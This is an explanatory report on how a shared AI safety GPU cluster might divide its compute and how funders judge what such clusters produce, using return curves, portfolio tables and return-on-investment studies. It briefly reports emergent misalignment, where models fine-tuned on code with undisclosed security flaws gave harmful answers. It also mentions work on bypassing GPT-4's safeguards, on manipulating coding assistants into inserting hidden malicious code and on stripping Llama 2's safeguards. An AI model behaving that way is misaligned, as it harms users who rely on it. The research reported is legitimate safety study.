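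A lottery would give a better answer because it assigns funding at random. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, 2024) compared winners and losers of a New Zealand grant lottery and found no clear effect on output, but it included only 88 researchers. A cluster could run the same comparison by drawing lots for some of its GPU time.

### Safety results at different scales

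No one seems to have systematically compared AI safety results by the GPU time they required, but individual cases show that some influential results required little GPU time.

One of the best known is emergent misalignment. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and doesn't tell the user. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. OpenAI's GPT-4o did this about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions. The researchers also trained a model on the same code in conversations where the user asks for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class. That model did not become harmful in other ways, so the flawed code alone wasn't the cause.

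One of the models they trained had 32 billion parameters. If each training example is about 500 tokens long, training it takes about 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁶), or 5.8 × 10¹⁷, operations, which is a little over one GPU-hour on an A100 at 40% of peak speed. A hundred such runs, with different data and random starting points, would leave most of a small project's 2,000 GPU-hours for testing the models.

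The pretraining studies by O'Brien and colleagues and by Tice and colleagues needed far more GPU time for each model than a small project gets. An operator who funded only small projects would rule out such work.

The cheap emergent misalignment result also depended on expensive models that someone else had already trained. And people are more likely to remember small projects with surprising results than the many that found nothing. The result is good evidence that a small project can matter a great deal, but we can't tell from it how often one does.

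### Two return curves

Much of the disagreement about project size is about how a project's value changes with the GPU time it gets. Most small projects have diminishing returns. Researchers run their most informative experiments first, so they learn less from the second thousand GPU-hours than from the first. But a large training run may be worth almost nothing below a certain scale.

Two simple formulas capture this for the 256-GPU cluster. The unit of value is one small project with its full request.

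- Small project: value = √(GPU-hours / 2,000)
- Pretraining run: value = V with at least 43,008 GPU-hours, and 0 with less

Under the first formula, a small project that gets half the GPU time it requested keeps 71% of its value. Equal shares are best for the small projects as a group, because an extra hour adds more to a project that has few hours than to one that has many. Under the second formula, spreading time is the worst choice, because a run that gets 60% of the time it requested produces nothing.

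The table compares four ways to use the fortnight's 86,016 GPU-hours. It assumes that thirty small projects and two pretraining runs are available, and that a run can't continue into the next fortnight.

| | Total value | If V = 5 | If V = 15 | If V = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything to the small projects (2,867 GPU-hours each) | 35.9 | 35.9 | 35.9 | 35.9 |
| One pretraining run, the rest to the small projects (1,434 each) | 25.4 + V | 30.4 | 40.4 | 55.4 |
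| Two pretraining runs | 2 × V | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| Small projects get 2,000 each, and one run gets the remaining 26,016 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The mixed portfolio in the second row is the best choice when a pretraining run is worth between about 10.5 and 25.4 small projects. Below that range the operator should run only small projects, and above it only large ones. The max-min fair division with one pretraining run, in the last row, is never the best choice under these assumptions, because nearly a third of the cluster goes to a run that can't finish.

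The mixed portfolio has a wide range because the small projects lose only 29% of their total value when they give up half the cluster. If each small project could use at most 2,000 GPU-hours, the first row would be worth only 30 and would leave 26,016 GPU-hours idle. A pretraining run would then need to be worth only 4.6 small projects to justify its block.

The square root may overstate the value of extra GPU time. It implies that a project with 25 times as much GPU time would be worth five times as much, but the language-processing papers with 21 to 36 times as much computing power had less than twice as many citations. If small projects gain that little from extra GPU time, cutting their awards would lose even less value, which strengthens the case for fitting in a large run.

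Risk favors small projects. If one pretraining run in five fails completely, a successful one has to be worth about 13 small projects, rather than 10.5, for the mixed portfolio to beat running only small ones. Small projects also fail, but rarely all at once. If thirty projects each have an independent 10% chance of an important result, the probability that none succeeds is about 4%.

A large run may also be useless without a second run to compare it with. If nobody has published a suitable baseline, the team needs the whole cluster for the fortnight, and its two models together must be worth more than 35.9 small projects. If a baseline exists, one run is enough and the mixed portfolio becomes possible again. The operator should therefore check which published models the team could reuse before granting a block.

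Reviewers still have to estimate V, and they have a poor record at fine distinctions. But deciding whether a run is worth more than ten small projects is a much coarser judgment than separating the 21st-best proposal from the 22nd. Reviewers can also break the decision into questions with clearer answers, such as whether a smaller model would do and what the team would learn from a negative result. If reviewers approve several runs and only one block is free, the operator can draw lots and offer the losing teams the next blocks.

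## How funders judge what a cluster produced

Reviewers who approve a large run are guessing what it will be worth. Funders could check that guess afterwards, but most figures that operators publish measure activity, such as the number of users and the papers they wrote. A cluster's survival can depend on such figures. The University of Alaska Fairbanks closed its supercomputing center in 2015, partly because university leaders felt nobody had explained its value to them, according to Snapp-Childs, Hart and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Return on Investment for Cyberinfrastructure*. The choice of measure also affects who gets GPU time, since an operator whose funder counts papers has a reason to prefer projects that produce them quickly.

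### What operators and funders publish

In its review of 2024, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS, 2024) reported that its cluster had supported about 350 researchers and 109 papers, 77 of them that year. The papers had more than 4,000 citations. CAIS didn't explain how it counted citations, but the figure probably comes from the Google Scholar page it keeps for the cluster's papers. The average is about 37 citations per paper, though a few well-known papers may account for much of the total. One paper, on automatically bypassing the safeguards of GPT-4 and other models, was the subject of a *New York Times* article.

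If the cluster had 256 GPUs throughout 2024, it could supply at most 2.25 million GPU-hours, or about 29,000 for each of that year's papers. That is more than 14 times the 2,000 GPU-hours requested for a small project in the example. Some papers may have needed far more than 2,000, or much of the GPU time may have been left unused or spent on work that never became a paper. People outside CAIS can't tell which without usage records.

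Public systems publish similar totals. The figures below come from CAIS, Snapp-Childs and colleagues, NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*, the University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs*, and ACCESS's *Impact*. XSEDE is the US program that ACCESS replaced in 2022.

| System | Period | People or projects | Research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAIS cluster | To the end of 2024 | About 350 researchers | 109 papers |
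| NAIRR | First two years | More than 600 research teams and 6,000 students | Descriptions of selected projects |
| Isambard-AI | First year, to July 2026 | About 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users | Descriptions of selected projects |
| ACCESS | September 2022 to June 1, 2026 | 58,952 users with an allocation | 4,542 publications that cite ACCESS |
| XSEDE | September 2016 to August 2022 | 32,000 users over its full eleven years | 11,233 papers that project leaders reported |

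These totals depend heavily on who counts and how. ACCESS counts everyone who has had an allocation since 2022, but only a little over 4,000 researchers run jobs in a typical month. XSEDE averaged about 1,870 papers a year and ACCESS about 1,210, even though ACCESS has twice as many projects. The difference is more likely to be because project leaders report papers in which they forgot to cite the program than because researchers have become less productive.

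The project descriptions are more informative about safety. NSF describes a team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette that tested whether someone could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting hidden malicious code. But staff chose these examples from hundreds of projects, so they are weak evidence about a typical award.

Governments have also paid for formal evaluations. Contracts Finder (2025), the British government's procurement site, lists a £265,224 contract to evaluate the AI Research Resource between February 2025 and March 2026. The evaluators were asked whether the program had led to more scientific output, a skilled workforce, wider use of AI and "safer AI". The contract cost about 0.1% as much as the £250 million program.

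NSF planned to evaluate the NAIRR pilot in one priority area, and safe, secure and trustworthy AI was one of the candidates. It proposed using interviews, document reviews and descriptive analysis. These methods can reveal problems with access but can't easily show what researchers would have done without the resource.

Private funders publish less. Open Philanthropy described its grant for the Hofvarpnir cluster in two sentences, which give the amount, the users and the focus area. The description includes no target for GPU-hours, papers or anything else that a reader could check later.

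### What each measure rewards

Suppose that every completed project on the 256-GPU cluster leads to one paper. If the operator runs only the thirty small projects, at 2,000 GPU-hours each, they produce 30 papers and use 70% of the fortnight's capacity. If it runs the pretraining project and 21 small ones, they produce 22 papers and use 99%. A funder that counts papers would prefer the first plan, and one that measures occupancy would prefer the second. If each small project's paper received 37 citations, CAIS's average, the second plan would produce more citations than the first only if the pretraining paper received more than 333.

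| Measure | Allocation rule it favors | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Occupancy | Open queues with backfill and preemptible jobs | A useless job counts as much as a useful one |
| Users served | Open queues and small awards | One short test can count as much as a year of research |
| Papers | Many small awards | Encourages researchers to split results and avoid risky projects |
| Citations | Merit review that favors established teams, and a few prominent large runs | Depends on fame and topic |
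| Methods that AI developers adopt | Merit review and reserved blocks | Slow, rare and hard to trace |
| Replaced cloud spending | Any rule that keeps expensive GPUs occupied | Researchers might never have bought the time |

The main benefit of tradable budgets is that researchers can run jobs in the week they most need them, and none of these measures reflects that. To find out whether the budgets helped, an operator would have to record how long urgent jobs waited.

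High citation counts may also have little to do with the funding. *The ripple effects of funding on researchers and output* reports that better-funded medical research labs had more highly cited top papers, but that this was already true before they received the money. Funding increased the number of papers but had no large effect on how often other researchers cited them.

Adoption is closer to what a safety funder wants. When the US and British AI safety institutes tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, for example, they relied on HarmBench, a standard set of tests from CAIS for attacks on language models and defenses against them. Such cases are rare, however, and companies don't always disclose which outside research they use. Large runs may be more likely to lead to adoption, because developers are more likely to trust a method tested at a realistic scale.

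### Replaced cloud spending

A funder can also ask what the same GPU time would have cost from a commercial cloud provider. Snapp-Childs, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the value of advanced computing infrastructure for supporting research*, give this ratio:

value for money = cloud price of the hours used / full cost of the cluster

The full cost includes staff, electricity, space, and buying and maintaining the machines. A ratio above 1 means the cluster was cheaper than renting.

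The result depends heavily on the cloud price. At 90% occupancy, the 256-GPU cluster supplies about 2.02 million GPU-hours a year. If it costs $3 million a year to own and run, the ratio is 1.35 at $2 per GPU-hour but only 0.67 at $1. Cloud companies charge much less for machines they may take back at any time. Snapp-Childs and colleagues recommend using the higher price for reserved machines, because most researchers expect a cluster to let their jobs finish.

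A funder could use this method to check a grant such as Hofvarpnir's. At two dollars per GPU-hour, the grant's $1,443,540 would rent about 722,000 GPU-hours, or 27 GPUs running constantly for three years. If the grant covered the cluster's full cost, the cluster would have to supply more GPU-hours than that to beat renting.

However, the ratio shows only whether the operator obtained GPU time cheaply. Most academics in the 2024 survey had no cloud budget, so free GPU time often doesn't replace any spending. Without the cluster, many of those researchers would have run a smaller experiment or none.

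### Return-on-investment studies of XSEDE

XSEDE's evaluators went further and put prices on its services and results. In *Use of accounting concepts to study research* (2023), Stewart, Costa and colleagues divided the market value of its services from 2014 to 2021 by what the government paid for them. The ratio was 1.87 using cautious prices and 3.24 using their best estimates. The services were mainly administration, training, and help with software. The study left out the value of the computers and of the research done on them.

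The two estimates differ mostly because they use different prices. The cautious estimate values an hour of online training at $9.98, the price of a class in Microsoft Excel, and the other values it at $95, the price of a course for Linux administrators. For long consulting projects, XSEDE staff asked research leaders how many months of work the help had saved them, and counted at most 24 months.

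One success had a large effect on the cautious estimate. XSEDE staff helped speed up the software of LIGO, the observatory that detected gravitational waves, which saved LIGO from buying about $75 million of hardware. The study credits XSEDE with half of that saving. Without that half, the overall ratio falls from 1.87 to about 1.61, and the ratio for the year of the LIGO work falls from 2.40 to just under 1.

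Many of the researchers worked for XSEDE and had a stake in the answer. They report that an earlier analysis helped end discussion at NSF of breaking up the program. To limit bias, they agreed on all the prices before calculating the ratios, and they published their data.

The 2024 study by Snapp-Childs and colleagues tried to value what researchers produced with XSEDE and its computers, which cost the federal government $308 million over six years. Its most conservative total is $3.7 billion:

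- **Grants, $2.6 billion.** XSEDE users won $4.5 billion in grants, and 58% of project leaders in a survey said that XSEDE was important in getting them.
- **Environmental protection, $1 billion.** California spent this much as a result of research that used XSEDE.
- **Papers, $17 million.** The study values each of the 11,233 papers at $1,475, the midpoint of the fees that journals charge to make a paper free to read.
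- **Everything else, about $75 million.** Most of this is the higher pay that students could expect after learning to use supercomputers.

Other people and facilities contributed to most of these results, so the researchers calculated how much credit XSEDE would need to break even:

minimum credit = (cost − value due to XSEDE alone) / value shared with others

The answer is 6.5% if $73 million is due to XSEDE alone and $3,629 million is shared. It falls to about 1% if XSEDE also gets some credit for saving lives and for larger environmental benefits.

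The largest items are doubtful because grants and state spending are costs to taxpayers, not benefits. If XSEDE's users hadn't won those grants, other researchers probably would have. With the grants excluded, XSEDE would break even only if it got about 23% of the credit for the remaining items. With the California spending excluded as well, the remaining items are worth about $92 million, which is less than a third of XSEDE's cost even if it gets full credit for them.

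This doesn't mean XSEDE was a bad investment, because a publishing fee is a poor estimate of what a paper is worth. At $1,475 each, all 109 CAIS papers would be worth about $161,000. Two weeks of GPU time on the example cluster, at two dollars per GPU-hour, costs more than that.

### Would the work have happened anyway?

A cluster's contribution is the difference between what researchers achieved with its GPUs and what they would have achieved without them. The researchers might otherwise have used another cluster, waited, trained a smaller model or given up. If a team would have rented GPUs six months later, the cluster gave everyone the result six months sooner, which may be worth much less than the result itself.

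Several providers can also claim the same paper. *Deep Ignorance*, the study of filtered training data, used GPUs from three sources. Each provider could fairly list the paper among its achievements, but a funder that combined their lists would count it three times.

The simplest approach is to ask the researchers. In XSEDE's surveys, 63% of project leaders with federal grants said they couldn't have completed their research without XSEDE. They had a reason to say so, since they wanted free computing to continue, and they may not have known what other computing they could have found. Snapp-Childs and colleagues concluded that they couldn't estimate what would have happened without XSEDE, because researchers had other options. But a funder can learn a good deal from the applicants it turned down, who had to rely on those options.

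### Comparing applicants on either side of a cut-off

Funded researchers often publish more than rejected ones, but they may have been stronger to begin with. A regression discontinuity design reduces this problem by comparing applicants who only just won with those who only just lost:

1. Reviewers score every application, and the funder sets a cut-off.
2. Evaluators record the later output of all applicants, including those the funder rejected.
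3. They fit one line relating score to output above the cut-off and another below it.
4. They measure the gap between the two lines at the cut-off, where the applicants are nearly equal in every respect except the award.

Funders sometimes make exceptions to the cut-off, so evaluators have to adjust the gap:

effect of an award = gap in average output / gap in the share of applicants funded

If teams just above the cutoff produced an average of 0.4 more papers than teams just below it, and 90% of the teams above and 10% of the teams below got GPU time, the estimated effect of GPU time is 0.4 / (0.9 − 0.1), or half a paper per team.

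*The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, an early version of a 2011 article by Jacob and Lefgren, used this method to study applications to the US National Institutes of Health from 1980 to 2000. Winning a standard research grant led to about one more publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%. Winning a postdoctoral fellowship also led to about one more, but that was a 20% increase because these younger researchers published less.

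Jacob and Lefgren suggest that the effect was small partly because rejected applicants found money elsewhere. If so, the result means that one funder's decision made little difference to applicants who had other options, not that research money is nearly useless. A safety researcher with no other source of GPUs could lose much more from a rejection, and the same method would show this if the cluster's operator kept track of rejected applicants.

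The main obstacle is the small number of applicants. If the output of different teams varies with a standard deviation of three papers, evaluators would need about 140 teams on each side of the cut-off to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-paper effect. The Alignment Project shortlisted 101 proposals and rejected 41, only some of which would have been close to the cut-off. Several funders would therefore have to combine their records. Even then, the method would measure the value of awards to borderline projects, not to the best ones. That estimate would still help a funder decide whether to make its cluster slightly larger or smaller.

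### Lotteries and rejected applicants

A lottery gives a cleaner comparison than a cut-off, but it also needs many applicants. In the earlier example, 15 small projects compete for nine places, so six lose each round. After 24 rounds, the operator would have about 140 losing projects to compare with the winners. But many losing teams would enter the next draw and win, so the comparison would mostly show the effect of waiting a fortnight. The operator should therefore record when each team finally got its GPUs.

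Without a lottery, a funder can still compare winners with everyone it rejected, adjusting for differences between the two groups. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* did this for British applicants and found no significant difference in papers or citations, though winners later received much more research income. A funder would call this program a success if it counted later grants as a benefit, as the XSEDE study did, but not if it counted papers.

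*The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* found no added output from Russian medical grants. Combined data from several countries showed a small benefit, but the study attributes it to the careers of young scientists who were already publishing often.

These follow-ups can miss unrecorded differences between applicants, such as how determined they are, but they take little work. A cluster operator could email each rejected team a year later and ask whether it ran the experiment, on what hardware, how much later and at what size. If most teams had run nearly the same experiment within a month or two, the operator would know that access to its GPUs made little difference to applicants of that kind.

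### Failed, withheld and ineffective research

Paper counts leave out most failures, including useful ones. If a team spends 2,000 GPU-hours learning that a safety method doesn't work, another team that never hears about the result may repeat the experiment. At the prices used earlier, the repeat would waste $4,000 of GPU time. A short note that takes a researcher two hours to write costs about $125, so it pays for itself if it has at least about a 3% chance of preventing one repeat.

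Some safety research also stays private. A team that finds a reliable way to get dangerous biological instructions from a model may decide not to publish it. Other groups keep work internal for different reasons. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review and Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes a line of research that remains largely non-public and mainly supports the nonprofit's other projects. A funder that counts only papers would give such work no credit. It could instead ask a trusted expert to read the results in confidence and report whether the team did what it had proposed. Outsiders couldn't check the expert's judgment, so this should be an exception.

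Research can count as safety research without making AI safer. The Center for AI Safety found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with models' general abilities and the computing power used to train them. A project could therefore report a better safety score mainly because it used a more capable model. Funders can guard against this by asking whether a method makes a model safer than an equally capable one that doesn't use it.

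Even a real improvement reduces risk only if someone uses it. Research on attacks can help attackers as well as defenders. One project on CAIS's list removed Llama 2's safeguards for a few hundred dollars. It came up in discussions in the US Congress, which suggests that it informed policymakers, but it also showed others that the attack was cheap. Nobody can observe the disasters that a safety project prevented, so a more practical test is to ask applicants which decision their result could change and check a year or two later whether it did.

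### How much to ask of researchers

Funders have good reasons to keep reports short. IFP, a science policy think tank, cites researchers who say they spend up to 44% of their time writing grant applications and reports. For a small project, a week spent on a report would be as hard to justify as a week spent on a proposal. Strict reporting could also push researchers toward projects with predictable results. And an early report may miss the most important effects, which can take years to appear.

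If funders collect almost no information about what projects produced, they can't learn from their mistakes. Reviewers who approved a failed pretraining run may approve a similar one next year, and nobody will know whether the projects they ranked highest did better than the rest.

Fuller reporting needn't take much time or money. ARDC, a small foundation that supports amateur radio and digital communications, has a team that compares completed projects with the goals their grantees set. The team reviewed 49 final reports this way for *Findings from the 2026 Grants Evaluation Team (GET)* (2026). A safety cluster could ask small projects for a one-page form listing the GPU-hours they used, what they found, what failed and what other computing they had. Filling it in would take about an hour and cost less than 2% of the award. The operator could fill in the GPU-hours from the scheduler's records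 and ask for a longer report only from teams that had used a reserved block.
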